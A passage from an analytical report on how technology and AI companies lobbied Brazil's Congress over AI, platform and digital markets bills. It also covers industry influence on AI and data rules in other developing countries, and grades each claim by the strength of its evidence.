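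Researchers at Netlab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, concluded that Google had in effect manipulated its search results. When they searched for the bill's number, the top result was a Google post headed "Learn About the Censorship Bill", which the company had paid to promote on its own search engine. Google denied altering its systems and told the competition authority that the researchers had relied on isolated examples without an adequate sample. Netlab's searches prove that Google paid to put its post at the top, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed the unpaid results.

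Asked about its lobbying, Google said that, like many companies, it regularly discusses policy with legislators and reports those contacts as local rules require. Those rules require very little reporting. The institute, since renamed the Digital Council, said that every company has the right to take part in lawmaking and elected legislators are responsible for judging what they hear. Amazon gave a similar answer and pointed to its investment and jobs in the region, according to CLIP's *Declarações enviadas por empresas de tecnologia a esta aliança jornalística*, a collection of replies to the wider Latin American investigation.

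### Núcleo's count of lobbyists

Núcleo searched LinkedIn and found 75 government-relations staff at 15 large technology companies. Two out of three had previously worked in public bodies such as ministries, legislatures or regulators. Meta had the most, with 19, followed by Google, including YouTube, with 13. About half of the 75 had joined their companies between 2021 and 2023. At least 11 had lobbied for other industries, including oil, mining, banking and tobacco.

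The team used snowball sampling, starting from a few known profiles and following LinkedIn's recommendations to similar ones. They kept only people who described their own job as public policy, government relations or something equivalent. The method misses anyone who has no profile or doesn't list their employer, so 75 is a minimum. It also excludes the staff of trade groups and law firms. The Digital Citizenship Institute's coordinator would not have appeared, although she made 255 recorded visits to Congress since September 2021, more than any other lobbyist Agência Pública identified.

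The share who came from public posts is less certain than the count, because a chain of recommendations tends to lead to people with similar careers. Núcleo also had no comparison group, and banks and energy companies hire former officials too, since lobbyists need experience in Brasília. The hiring between 2021 and 2023 coincided with the debate on PL 2630, but technology companies were hiring heavily around the world for much of that time.

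According to *Brazil*, a report by the Dutch research group SOMO, the companies held 1,850 lobbying meetings between 2019 and 2025, which gives some idea of how they used their lobbying capacity. Data Privacy Brasil, a non-profit that has often opposed the companies, employs people who do similar work, but no comparable count exists for non-profit groups, so the size of the imbalance is unknown.

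### The AI bill in the Senate

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338 in 2023. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans those that pose an excessive risk, such as autonomous weapons. Organisations responsible for high-risk systems must be open about how they manage data and must prevent discriminatory bias. Pacheco's original list of high-risk uses included hiring, credit scoring, admission to education, medical diagnosis and biometric identification. By late 2024 the draft also covered systems that automatically select, recommend and distribute content, such as those on YouTube, TikTok, X and Meta's services.

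The Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024, after several last-minute disputes. Núcleo's account, published by the Pulitzer Center as *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), shows who asked for what.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate only the high-risk uses that the law itself names | The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and technology companies | The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rejected their proposals |
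| Take content recommendation off the high-risk list | Senator Marcos Rogério, in an amendment | Gomes accepted it |
| Protect freedom of expression wherever the bill mentions "information integrity" | Opposition senators, encouraged by company lobbying | The text often pairs the two terms |
| Let developers train models on online content without paying copyright fees | Several senators; a software trade group and other bodies attacked the copyright rules | Pacheco rejected the amendments |

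Brazilian businesses disagreed with the government over the list of high-risk uses as much as foreign companies did. CNI represents Brazilian manufacturers, most of which will buy AI systems rather than build them. A factory owner who installs a system to screen job applicants wants to know in advance which rules will apply, which is impossible if the regulator can add uses to the list later. The government wanted the regulator to have that power because new uses will appear after the law passes. The Ministry of Development, Industry, Trade and Services agreed with CNI that investors needed more legal certainty. It said it had met with various organisations about the bill and that CNI had not got everything it asked for.

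These objections are reasonable and CNI made them openly. Technology companies may also have encouraged some domestic opposition. Anonymous participants in the fight over PL 2630 told Núcleo that technology lobbyists had pressed national confederations with little connection to the subject to publicly oppose the bill. Nobody has shown that lobbyists did the same with CNI over AI, and CNI had its own reasons to object.

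The term "information integrity" led to another dispute about censorship. The bill defined it as an information environment that promotes reliable, diverse and accurate information while fostering freedom of expression. Opposition senators feared that officials would use the phrase to control what platforms show. Rafael Zanatta, who directs Data Privacy Brasil and supported the idea, conceded that experts did not agree on what it meant. Criticizing a vague term in a law that imposes heavy duties is fair, whoever the critic is.

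Removing recommendation systems mattered most to the platforms because it freed their central product from the bill's strictest duties. The Senate's record shows that Rogério proposed the change and that Gomes, who had rejected much of what industry wanted, accepted it. Reporters Without Borders blamed the change on pressure from technology companies and far-right parties. People working in and around the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that companies were drafting amendments for senators. This doesn't establish who drafted this amendment, and nobody has published metadata like those from 2022.

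The reporters asked for the names of outsiders who attended the Senate's meetings on 3 to 5 December 2024, when the committee on AI was finishing its work. The security department refused, saying that visitors' names were personal information under the data protection law. The lower house answers similar requests, so the public could identify a company's representatives when they lobbied on a bill there but not when they lobbied on the same bill in the Senate. Since 2023, the companies had also shifted to working mostly through trade groups, law firms and established lobbying firms instead of speaking in their own names.

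Under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, the amendment clearly shifted policy towards the industry's interest, but there is no documented action by a company that caused the shift. Senators who disliked PL 2630 had their own reasons to want algorithms left alone. They could also argue that duties for social media belong in a law about social media. But Lira had already declared such a law dead by the time they made that argument, so taking the systems out of the AI bill meant no new rule would cover them.

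### The AI bill in the lower house

A special committee took over the bill in 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the centre-right Progressistas party, as rapporteur. From 22 to 25 September, Ribeiro and the committee's chair and vice-chair toured companies in Silicon Valley in a delegation from the parliamentary front for free markets. Business leaders from the bank BTG Pactual and the company Pax also went. Brazil's consul-general in San Francisco reported on the trip in a cable to the foreign ministry (Itamaraty), *Comissão especial sobre IA* (2025).

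His cable is the fullest official record of what companies said to the people rewriting the bill. The delegation met Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and visited Apple, Nvidia, xAI, Palantir and Anthropic. Apple had no objections to the AI bill. Its staff said they did not intend to build large general-purpose models and were much more worried about the digital markets bill. When the deputies asked Anthropic for advice, Michael Sellitto suggested that the law focus on what existing regulators, such as those for health, finance and data protection, do not already cover. Anthropic also stressed the importance of safeguards for the most advanced models and of compulsory red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before it goes on sale.

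According to the consul-general, Anthropic and OpenAI already did this testing. A company gives up little by supporting a duty it already meets, and on Stigler's theory it might hope the duty would burden smaller rivals. The consul-general considered this and thought the requirement would neither keep the American companies out of Brazil nor harm Brazilian start-ups that build on models already tested to that standard. His conclusion seems sensible, although a start-up that trained its own model would face higher costs. The example also shows that not every company proposal is an attempt to weaken the law.

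Not every company on the tour stood to gain from weaker rules. The consulate and Brazil's finance ministry had arranged a visit to Credo AI, whose managers talked about the consultancy business that AI regulation creates. The deputies found that meeting particularly useful for revising the bill because it covered audits and the division of liability. Credo AI has its own bias, though, because it benefits from more compliance work.

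The consul-general noted that the American companies were very interested in Brazil's bill because other emerging markets might copy it. His report is a summary that contains no detailed requests about particular clauses, and he also wanted to promote Brazil's image. It is still far better evidence than exists for the Senate stage.

Ribeiro's other contacts have drawn more criticism. Lourenço (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Ribeiro visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. The consul-general's account of September 2025 does not include any of the three, so he may have visited them at another time. The visits are less troubling than the Brazilian senator's sponsored trip to a tobacco plant in Bologna, because the companies did not pay for them. But taxpayers paid to give one side access to him,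 and the value of such a trip depends on whether he spent comparable time with the people whom AI systems affect.

His role in tax policy is a more serious concern. In February 2026 the speaker, Hugo Motta, made him rapporteur of a bill that gives tax relief to data centres. The government originally estimated that the relief would reduce revenue by 7.2 billion reais between 2026 and 2028. Companies that would build or use the data centres would also have to obey the AI law, and Ribeiro was now writing the terms of both the tax relief and that law. In Uzbekistan the official in charge of BAT's joint venture also decided what happened to the health decree, with bad results for health. The federal government and Motta also helped create Ribeiro's conflict, the government by proposing the tax relief and Motta by choosing him.

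In June 2026 the AI bill's rapporteur asked Congress to give the data centre bill priority but ruled out putting the incentives into the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Keeping the bills separate makes it harder to trade a tax break for a weaker safety duty in a single vote, but it does not prevent an informal bargain across the two.

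Lourenço also reports, from unnamed people in the lower house, that Aguinaldo Ribeiro worked with Lira to weaken the digital markets bill. Humberto Ribeiro of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil finds it hard not to suspect that the legislator is serving the industry's interests. The pattern fits that suspicion, but it also fits a sincere belief that light rules and low taxes bring investment. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA* (2026) reports that his stated aim is a "living law" for AI. That could mean a list of high-risk uses that a regulator can extend, which the government wanted and CNI opposed. It could also mean a thin statute that leaves the real duties to later rules, written when press attention has faded. The text of his report should show which he means.

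The lower house postponed votes planned for June and July 2026, and the bill was still pending there in early December, two years after the Senate passed it. On 3 December, the day the house voted on digital markets, Ribeiro was in the United States speaking about AI law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026).

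### The digital markets bill

PL 4675, which the Lula government sent to Congress in 2025, would create a digital markets department inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority. Cade could designate a very large company as having "systemic relevance" and then impose special duties on it, such as making its services work with those of rivals. The bill follows the logic of the European Union's Digital Markets Act and does not regulate what users post.

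Companies had objected before the text existed. In a presentation to deputies, the trade group Latin American Internet Association (ALAI) admitted that it had not seen the government's draft but listed its risks, including unclear criteria, no proof of market failure, excessive powers for Cade and weak rights of defence. It had commissioned a study to support its case. Apple told the deputies visiting California that forced compatibility could stop it from launching features such as live translation through its earphones. The consul-general observed that Apple presented this as a user privacy issue, though forced compatibility could also expose its trade secrets. Protecting privacy and protecting trade secrets can both be good reasons to limit a rule.

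The rapporteur, Aliel Machado, said in late 2025 that he wanted to move quickly but would not rush. He told Correio da Manhã (2025) that the bill was in favour of Brazil and competition, not against the technology companies. He also said he had spoken with representatives of the American embassy.

In July 2026 he published a narrower version. It limited which companies Cade could designate and relaxed some of their duties to reduce resistance from business, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Relator restringe empresas alvo de projeto do governo para estimular concorrência digital* (2026). *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* (Silva, 2026) explains that fewer companies were covered because a company had to meet several criteria together, and adds that the vote had been delayed. The bill still seems to cover its main targets. *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência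 de mercados digitais* (Andrade, 2026) finds that the text the lower house passed could apply to practically all the big technology companies, and The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) lists Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft. Most of the companies dropped from the bill were therefore probably smaller ones, which is consistent with its purpose.

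In November, *Sob pressão dos EUA, Câmara negocia mudanças em projeto* (Verenicz, 2026) reported that deputies were negotiating further changes to the bill under pressure from the United States, which had opened a trade investigation of Brazil under Section 301. Opponents called the bill "censorship 2.0", while a group of organisations published a letter defending it, according to *Organizações lançam carta defendendo projeto que regula mercados digitais* (Melo, 2026). *PL das big techs* (Escardovelli, 2026), citing unnamed people in government and Congress, reported that Amazon had pressed the rapporteur and that technology lobbying was partly responsible for two postponements of the debate. Shortly before the vote, the farming, public security and evangelical caucuses all came out against the bill, according to *O alinhamento das bancadas do agro, segurança pública e evangélicos contra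 PL* (Gullino, 2026).

The lower house passed the digital markets competition bill anyway on 3 December. The official report, Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, lists the amendments that failed. One would have let Cade designate a company only after finally convicting it of an offence, which would have turned a preventive law into a punishment for past conduct. Another would have given the final say on each designation to Congress, the body that companies lobby most successfully.

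Adriana Ventura, the vice-chair of the AI committee who had been on the Silicon Valley tour, proposed limiting Cade to the duties named in the bill. CNI had wanted the same kind of closed list in the AI bill. Her party, Novo, favours free markets, so she could have proposed this without a company's suggestion. The house also rejected a left-wing proposal to stop companies from charging rivals for compatibility. These fees could considerably weaken the compatibility duty if Cade lets companies set them high.

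### Why some bills passed

The law on children's online safety is the clearest defeat for the companies. Meta's managers had raised bills on protecting children online with the former president Jair Bolsonaro in April 2025, at a meeting where everyone signed a non-disclosure agreement. Congress passed PL 2628 only months later. *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* (Görgen, 2025) describes the debate reviving during a few weeks of headlines about the Supreme Court, American pressure and accusations made by Felca, a YouTuber whose video on the sexual exploitation of children online reached a huge audience that August. Right-wing legislators and influencers also called this bill censorship, but few deputies wanted to defend delaying child protection to voters.

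The "censorship" label helped to defeat PL 2630 but failed against the digital markets bill and the children's bill. It fitted the digital markets bill poorly because that bill's duties concern prices and access for rivals. It fitted the children's bill better, but that bill addressed a vivid harm to children, whom nobody could accuse of seeking power over speech. PL 2630 combined duties on political content, advertising and payments to the press, which gave every company and most deputies something to dislike. Its supporters also lost the argument over speech in a country where about half the voters had just backed the opposing presidential candidate.

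The time companies had to organise is a less convincing explanation. Lira blamed the collapse of PL 2630 on the eight days he thought the house had given them. But they had well over a year to oppose the digital markets bill, and it passed. The government had prepared that bill with about 300 contributions from 72 participants, and its rapporteur spent months trading limited concessions for votes. He could also rely on an existing authority, so nobody had to trust a new regulator.

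The companies may also have damaged their own case. A lobbyist with decades of experience in Congress told Agência Pública that the companies' 2023 campaign had tied them to the far right and would produce a backlash. In 2025 the Supreme Court reinterpreted Brazil's internet law to make platforms liable for some criminal content. The ruling imposed part of what the companies had blocked in Congress, so they had less to gain from stopping every bill.

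Four bills are too few to separate these causes, and the Senate could still stall or weaken the digital markets bill. Whether a bill passes is also a poor measure of how well lawmakers resisted lobbying. The AI bill passed the Senate fairly comfortably after recommendation systems were removed from it, and Apple, at least, then had no objections to it. The AI bill also has no public champion like Felca and no single authority ready to enforce it. Its best-organised supporters are probably copyright holders who want payment for training data. When Silva was trying to rescue PL 2630 in 2023, payments for artists and journalists were among the first things he offered to drop.

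## How do AI companies influence policy in other developing countries?

Journalists in Brazil could draw on entry logs, file metadata and a consul-general's cable. In most other developing states the evidence is patchier, and strong and weak claims often appear together. A claim is documented if an official record, a published text or the company's own words support it. It is reported if journalists or researchers rely mainly on interviews or on material that outsiders cannot inspect. It is alleged if a critic or an interested party asserts it without publishing evidence. It is usually easier to establish what a company did than whether it changed a rule, so the table has separate grades for each.

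| Case | What companies or funders did | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, AI bills | Visits to legislators: documented | Deliberate obstruction: alleged |
| Chile, AI bill | Public objections: documented | None established |
| Ecuador, data protection rules | Help with drafting: reported | Weaker rules: alleged |
| Nigeria, AI strategy | A joint workshop and guidance from a Google report: documented | A softer approach to regulation: alleged |
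| Rwanda, AI policy | Help from Germany and the World Economic Forum: documented | None established |
| Tony Blair Institute | Money from Oracle's founder: documented. Promotion of Oracle: reported, and denied | None established for AI rules |
| Nigeria, data protection orders | Meta's warning that it might close services: documented | None visible |
| Kenya, outsourcing bill | Complaints about lawsuits: documented by the president's own account | A bill to protect clients: documented |
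| India, AI advisory | Public objections: documented | Permission rule dropped: documented. Objections as the cause: likely |
| Vietnam, AI law | Consultation on a public draft: documented | Changes before adoption: documented. Cause: unknown |

### Direct lobbying

The widest count of technology lobbying comes from an investigation that Agência Pública led in 2025 with the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism (CLIP) and 15 other news organisations. *How Big Tech's 'Invisible Hand' Reaches Latin American Regulators* (Peñarredonda, Ronderos et al., 2025) reports 2,977 "influence actions" by companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and by the trade groups and law firms that work for them. Most of these actions took place between 2019 and June 2025.

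According to its notes on method, Agência Pública counted meetings as influence actions, along with requests for meetings, courtesy visits, gifts, invitations to events, training for public bodies, company statements on bills, and revolving-door cases. The reporters used more than 180 public sources. They took entries from Chile's lobbying register and from the diaries Brazil publishes for some officials. In countries without such records, they filed freedom of information requests and searched building logs, press archives and social media. They sorted the actions by subject with an AI model and checked the results by hand, but 1,245 of the 2,977 records were too vague to classify, so the total cannot show how much of the lobbying concerned AI.

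The data also can't show which governments the companies lobbied hardest, because a country that keeps good records will seem to have more lobbying than one that keeps none. The team warns against such comparisons. Even in Chile, officials do not have to record a conversation in a restaurant. Peñarredonda and colleagues describe 1,516 direct or indirect representatives of the companies who dealt with 2,508 officials, but according to the method notes, the first figure includes 69 people from civil society groups and the second includes people who only signed a bill. CLIP disclosed that one partner, the Indonesian outlet Tempo, had received grants from Google and Meta.

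ALAI, the trade group that objected to Brazil's digital markets bill before reading it, is active in several countries. Fourteen technology companies sit on its board, each paying up to $50,000 a year. Its income, all from technology companies, passed $1 million in 2023. That is a small budget for a regional organisation, but its members also lobby on their own. ALAI told the reporters that it represents the whole sector and uses the normal formal channels, and that a democracy needs a range of views on policy.

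In Colombia, ALAI's manager for the Andean region, Pablo Nieto, made 22 recorded visits to members of Congress between October 2023 and December 2024. *Colombia avanza en la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), a press release from the technology ministry (MinTIC), mentions nine pending AI bills and welcomes a new commission to reconcile them. Peñarredonda and colleagues report that a congressman, Diego Caicedo, pushed for such a commission just as another committee was preparing to do the same work. The legislator Alirio Uribe, who had promoted several of the bills, told them that the commission "was created to obstruct all the projects" and that it produced "inane articles".

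Between then and September 2025, Congress passed only one AI measure, which raises penalties for fraud committed with AI tools. A later bill was still before committees of both houses in March 2026, when the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a group of academics and other interested parties, sent Congress its comments, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026).

The delay suited companies that wanted few rules, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. Nine overlapping bills are a good reason to set up a commission. Nieto's visits average about three every two months, which is normal for a trade group, and the visitor logs don't show what he asked for. In April 2025, Caicedo appeared in a video with Nieto at an ALAI conference in Mexico City, where Nieto advised legislators to "create frameworks that promote AI". That was seven months after Caicedo proposed the commission, so the video is evidence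 of a friendly relationship but doesn't establish why he proposed it. Uribe had an interest too, since the shelved bills were partly his. Drafts showing which articles the commission cut, and who had asked for the cuts, would be better evidence than the number of visits. Caicedo did not answer the reporters' questions.

Another Colombian episode is less ambiguous. In 2024, the lawyer Lorenzo Villegas spoke at a public hearing on a bill that would have applied Colombian data law to companies that process Colombians' data abroad. He had represented Google against the country's data protection regulator since 2020 in a case about the same issue. At the hearing he repeated Google's arguments and did not tell Congress that he worked for the company. Villegas says he was invited as an expert in technology law, and some civil society groups shared his worry about press freedom. Legislators could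 still have mistaken him for an independent expert, which Congress could have prevented by asking witnesses to name their clients. Congress shelved the bill.

### Chile's bill and its former science minister

Technology companies publicly objected to Chile's AI bill, which the government sent to Congress in May 2024 and the lower house passed in October 2025. The bill sorts systems by risk, bans those with unacceptable risk, and allows fines of up to about $1.5 million. *Tech companies push to stop Chile's AI regulation plans* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) reports that executives called the proposal too rigid and cited Europe's lag behind the United States as a warning. Felipe Ramírez, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Chile, said his company was not against regulation but disliked processes that took too long. He said some companies might wait for the law before starting a project that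 could turn out to be illegal.

AWS was about to open three data centres in Chile at a cost of $4 billion, so ministers had reason to listen. Ramírez's point about legal uncertainty is sensible, but it could also support passing the bill quickly, since a company waiting for the law would wait longer if the Senate delayed. Aldo Valle, the science minister, responded to general criticism of the bill by saying that it let companies innovate without prior state approval, and that the real question was which rules Chile's AI would follow.

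Some of the criticism came from universities. Matías Aránguiz, a law professor, complained that the government was adding to the regulatory burden and neglecting investment. He later developed his criticisms with another lawyer and a mathematician in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), which sets out tensions and limitations in the bill's design. A government cannot dismiss an objection as lobbying just because a company shares it. In July 2026 the bill was still with a Senate committee, according to the national chamber of commerce's weekly summary of legislation, *Movimientos proyectos semana del 06 al 10 de julio* (CNC, 2026). A new president had taken office in March, which could explain the slow progress even if companies did nothing to delay the bill.

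The investigation's main Chilean finding concerns Aisén Etcheverry, who was science minister when the government introduced the bill. She had worked for AWS as a public policy manager for about five months in 2018, promoting rules that would favor the use of its cloud services. A month after leaving, she joined the economy ministry, where she helped create the Data Observatory, a foundation to use the huge volumes of data from Chile's telescopes. In 2019 she sat on the committee that chose its founding partners. According to Agência Pública's *Chile* (2025), AWS offered $12.7 million in computing credits and one dollar in cash. The only other qualified bidder, a Chilean university, offered $2.6 million in cash as well as services, and the committee accepted both bids.

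In August 2023 the Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government acts, found that Etcheverry should have recused herself. He opened no disciplinary case because she had left the economy ministry, though by then she was running the science ministry. Etcheverry denies any conflict of interest. She argues that AWS met the requirements in an open process and that her work at AWS had nothing to do with the project.

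The following month she met two AWS policy executives in New York. *Oficio Nº 00299/2025*, by science ministry lawyer Vial Pérez (2025), lists this meeting and others abroad with Google, Nvidia, Meta and the data centre company Equinix. It explains that none of them is in the lobbying register because Chilean law does not treat meetings on official missions abroad as lobbying. The ministry published her trips but named the participants and subjects only when a journalist asked.

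Her record is mixed evidence of industry capture. The finding against her is documented, but it concerns a contract for a data project. She was the minister responsible for the government's AI bill, which AWS complained about. Her later data centre plan was more favourable to the industry, and she did not answer when reporters asked about AWS's role in it.

### Help with drafting

Companies that help write the first draft of a rule have less need to lobby against it later. According to the news outlet Primicias, industry associations took part in drafting the first regulation under Ecuador's 2021 data protection law, while other groups had almost no say. Agência Pública's *Zero sanctions in Ecuador due to a weak personal data protection law* (2025) names ALAI, a local technology chamber and a Peruvian law firm in connection with the rules. Data protection rules affect AI too, because they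 limit what developers may do with personal information. Fabrizio Peralta, the data protection superintendent, met Nieto in 2024 and attended ALAI's conference in 2025. He says ALAI has never asked him for anything except to be heard. His reply addresses his own decisions but not the drafting of the regulation, which dates from 2023, before those meetings.

The best-known African example is Nigeria's national AI strategy of April 2025. The legal scholar Samuel Ugwumba, in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, quotes the government's statement that a Google report, *AI Sprinters*, "guided" the strategy. In that report Google urges governments to adopt "cloud-first" policies everywhere, which means renting computing over the internet, a service Google sells, before buying their own servers. Ugwumba adds that the government created the strategy workshop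 jointly with Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that Google committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting the strategy.

In Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, Okolo also writes that the three companies supported the drafting, but she doesn't describe what they did. So the companies' involvement is documented in the government's own words, but there is no documentation that they wrote particular passages. Ugwumba's charge that regulated companies "co-author" the rules goes further than this evidence. A workshop can set the agenda without producing any text, and a government may cite a report as guidance because it already agreed with it. Cloud services may also be the cheapest choice for a ministry with unreliable electricity.

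The evidence is still enough to justify checking the strategy's recommendations against Google's. If officials took advice from all three companies and none from, say, a university that runs its own servers, they may not have heard the case against renting. Okolo (2026), in *Multilateralism*, makes the more serious accusation that technology companies have pressed for weaker data privacy rules, but she gives no example.

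Rwanda developed its national AI policy with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual meeting in Davos and gets much of its income from member companies. GIZ does not sell cloud services. The Forum's independence is less clear because its members include technology companies, although nobody has shown that they used their membership to change the policy. The Forum's role in the drafting is public, so critics can examine it.

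Rwanda's policy calls for "partnering with global players while also building local skills". Anthropic has since made an agreement with the government, and OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme in January 2026 to bring AI into Rwandan health care. These deals came after the policy, so they do not prove that anyone wrote it with them in mind. In Zimbabwe, UNESCO gave technical assistance for the national strategy, launched in March 2026, with money from an American foundation. The strategy has no clear budget of its own, and if the government cannot pay to carry it out, it will depend on whoever offers to do so.

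The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a non-profit founded by the former British prime minister, works with governments in more than 40 countries, and technology is one of its main subjects. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. In September 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that he had given or pledged about £257 million since 2021. It also reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that the institute had promoted Oracle's products to governments it was advising.

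The institute rejects this. It describes Oracle as a separate organisation and says it keeps its intellectual independence and does not push donors' commercial interests. The money is documented, but the claim of promotion rests on testimony from staff, many of them unnamed. Former employees may have grievances, but they were in a position to know whether the promotion took place.

Some of the institute's public advice conflicts with cloud companies' interests. Tay PeiChin, who leads policy work there, warned in February 2026 that governments which build a data centre and hire an outside company to manage it risk becoming locked in to that company. But advice in a conference speech does little harm to a donor's business, so a government would learn more from what the institute recommends in private when Oracle is one of the bidders. Such purchases also affect rulemaking, because they make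 a government more dependent on the supplier.

### Threats to leave and promises to invest

Nigeria's competition commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy policy, after an investigation lasting more than three years. The data protection commission fined Meta a further $32.8 million and ordered it, among other things, to get the commission's approval before sending Nigerians' personal data abroad. A tribunal upheld the $220 million fine in April 2025. Meta then warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid the risk of enforcement.

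Meta's warning that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram carried weight because small businesses across the country sell through them. Meta did have an argument, since it runs its services from data centres in several countries and could hardly wait for a permit whenever data crossed a border. The competition commission called the warning a calculated move to turn the public against the commission, and pointed out that Meta had paid a much bigger settlement in Texas without threatening to leave. In October 2025 Meta settled with the data protection commission, and Facebook and Instagram stayed available.

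A country smaller than Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, could not have been so sure that Meta was bluffing. The case was about data protection and advertising, but regulators can use the same powers over AI. Brazil's data authority did so when it temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts.

In Kenya, by contrast, the government offered to change the law in a company's favour. Sama, an American outsourcing company, had hired Kenyans to moderate content for Meta and to label disturbing material for OpenAI. Doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of these workers. Moderators sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta. A bill introduced in the Senate that year would have let outsourced workers sue only the outsourcing company, not its client.

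In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had complained to him about being taken to court, and that the government had changed the law so that this would not happen again. The bill had not in fact passed. His remark is unusually direct evidence that a company's complaint led to a promise of legal change, though it came from a politician who wanted credit for creating jobs. It does not show whether Meta or OpenAI asked for anything.

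Supporters of the bill could argue that foreign clients need to know who the employer is before they sign a contract. But Meta chose what the moderators had to look at and how they worked, and it has far more money than a local contractor to compensate them. The fear of losing the work was realistic because Meta moved its moderation to Ghana after the lawsuits. Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, a longer version of Ugwumba's argument, treats the move as part of a wider pattern. If Ghana offered clients the same protection, Kenya would gain nothing from weakening its law.

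Promises of investment can come with conditions unrelated to regulation, such as a commitment to buy the investor's services. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. According to iAfrica, the project stalled after the government did not commit to buying as much computing capacity as the companies demanded. Kenya may have lost jobs by refusing, but it avoided paying for years for capacity it might not have used.

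Some governments offer light rules without being asked. Demian Reidel, then an adviser to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted the country to American technology companies as a "hedge" against growing regulatory risk in the United States and Europe, according to El Cronista's *Milei quiere convertir a Argentina en un centro mundial de inteligencia artificial*. He had organised meetings between Milei and OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta. OpenAI later chose Argentina for a data centre complex worth $25 billion. Cheap land and energy could have mattered as much as the promise of light rules, and the complex has been announced but not yet built. Still, a company negotiating in neighbouring Chile could now press for lighter rules by mentioning Argentina, without making a threat.

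### Objections after publication

India's technology ministry caused a public dispute on 1 March 2024 when it told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and gave them 15 days to report on what they had done. A week earlier, a minister had said that Google's Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist broke Indian law.

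Founders and investors criticized the advisory on social media within days, including Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, who called it a bad move. The deputy technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on 4 March that it applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement or the reporting deadline. Platforms still had to warn users that a model's answers might be unreliable, and to label or mark synthetic content that could mislead people.

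The critics' objections probably caused the change, given its timing and the minister's public reply to them, but that does not make it troubling interference. The advisory did not specify how much testing was enough, and every developer keeps testing a model after release. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to demand permission, and digital rights advocates also objected, partly because officials could have used the requirement to block chatbots that criticised the government. The objections were public, so anyone could judge them. Companies may also have made the same case privately, but they had little need to. If the ministry had asked a few engineers and lawyers for comments before publishing, it might have kept a narrower rule, such as a duty to report serious failures, and avoided an embarrassing retreat.

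Vietnam's science ministry put a draft AI law out for comment in autumn 2025. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The draft had four levels of risk, the highest of which was "unacceptable". The final law has three, plus a separate list of prohibited acts. Operators of systems already in use have a year to comply, or 18 months if the systems are used in health, education or finance.

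Longer deadlines help companies, but they also help Vietnamese hospitals and banks, which might otherwise have had to switch off systems they relied on. Three risk levels and a list of bans may also forbid as much as four levels would. Comparing the drafts shows what changed but not who asked for the changes. The speed of drafting may have helped industry more than any single change did, since few patients' groups can respond to a long draft in a few weeks. Vietnam's law also leaves much of the detail to later decrees, so companies that did not get what they wanted in December could try again when those decrees are written.

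### Are African strategies weak by design?

Ugwumba argues that AI strategies in Africa rest on the idea of development, which can justify both sides of almost any dispute. He thinks this is the main problem there, and that looking for lobbying misses it. The African Union's 2024 strategy calls on foreign partners to speed up the use of AI, but also warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty. Officials can't use the idea of development to choose between these two positions when considering a particular contract.

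The same idea determines how the strategies classify companies. The African Union has a category of "Development Partners" that includes foreign technology companies alongside African governments. Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems", and Ugwumba objects that it has no category for regulated entities. Once officials think of a company as a helper, they will see its advice on the rules as more help and won't ask about its conflict of interest. He thinks this weakens regulation even if no company has lobbied. He would replace the general aim with duties an inspector could check, such as equal pay for outsourced AI workers and people in equivalent local jobs, or mental health care for content moderators.

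Ugwumba is right that the labels in a strategy can shape the law that follows. But Nigeria's conduct counts against the stronger claim that governments using these frameworks cannot say no to companies. The competition commission fined Meta $220 million while another part of the government was working with Meta on the AI strategy. Nigeria's data protection law applied to foreign companies whatever the strategy called them. A separate regulator, with its own legal powers and no part in the partnership, protected the public. The danger he describes would be greater if the ministry that ran the workshop also wrote and enforced a future AI law.

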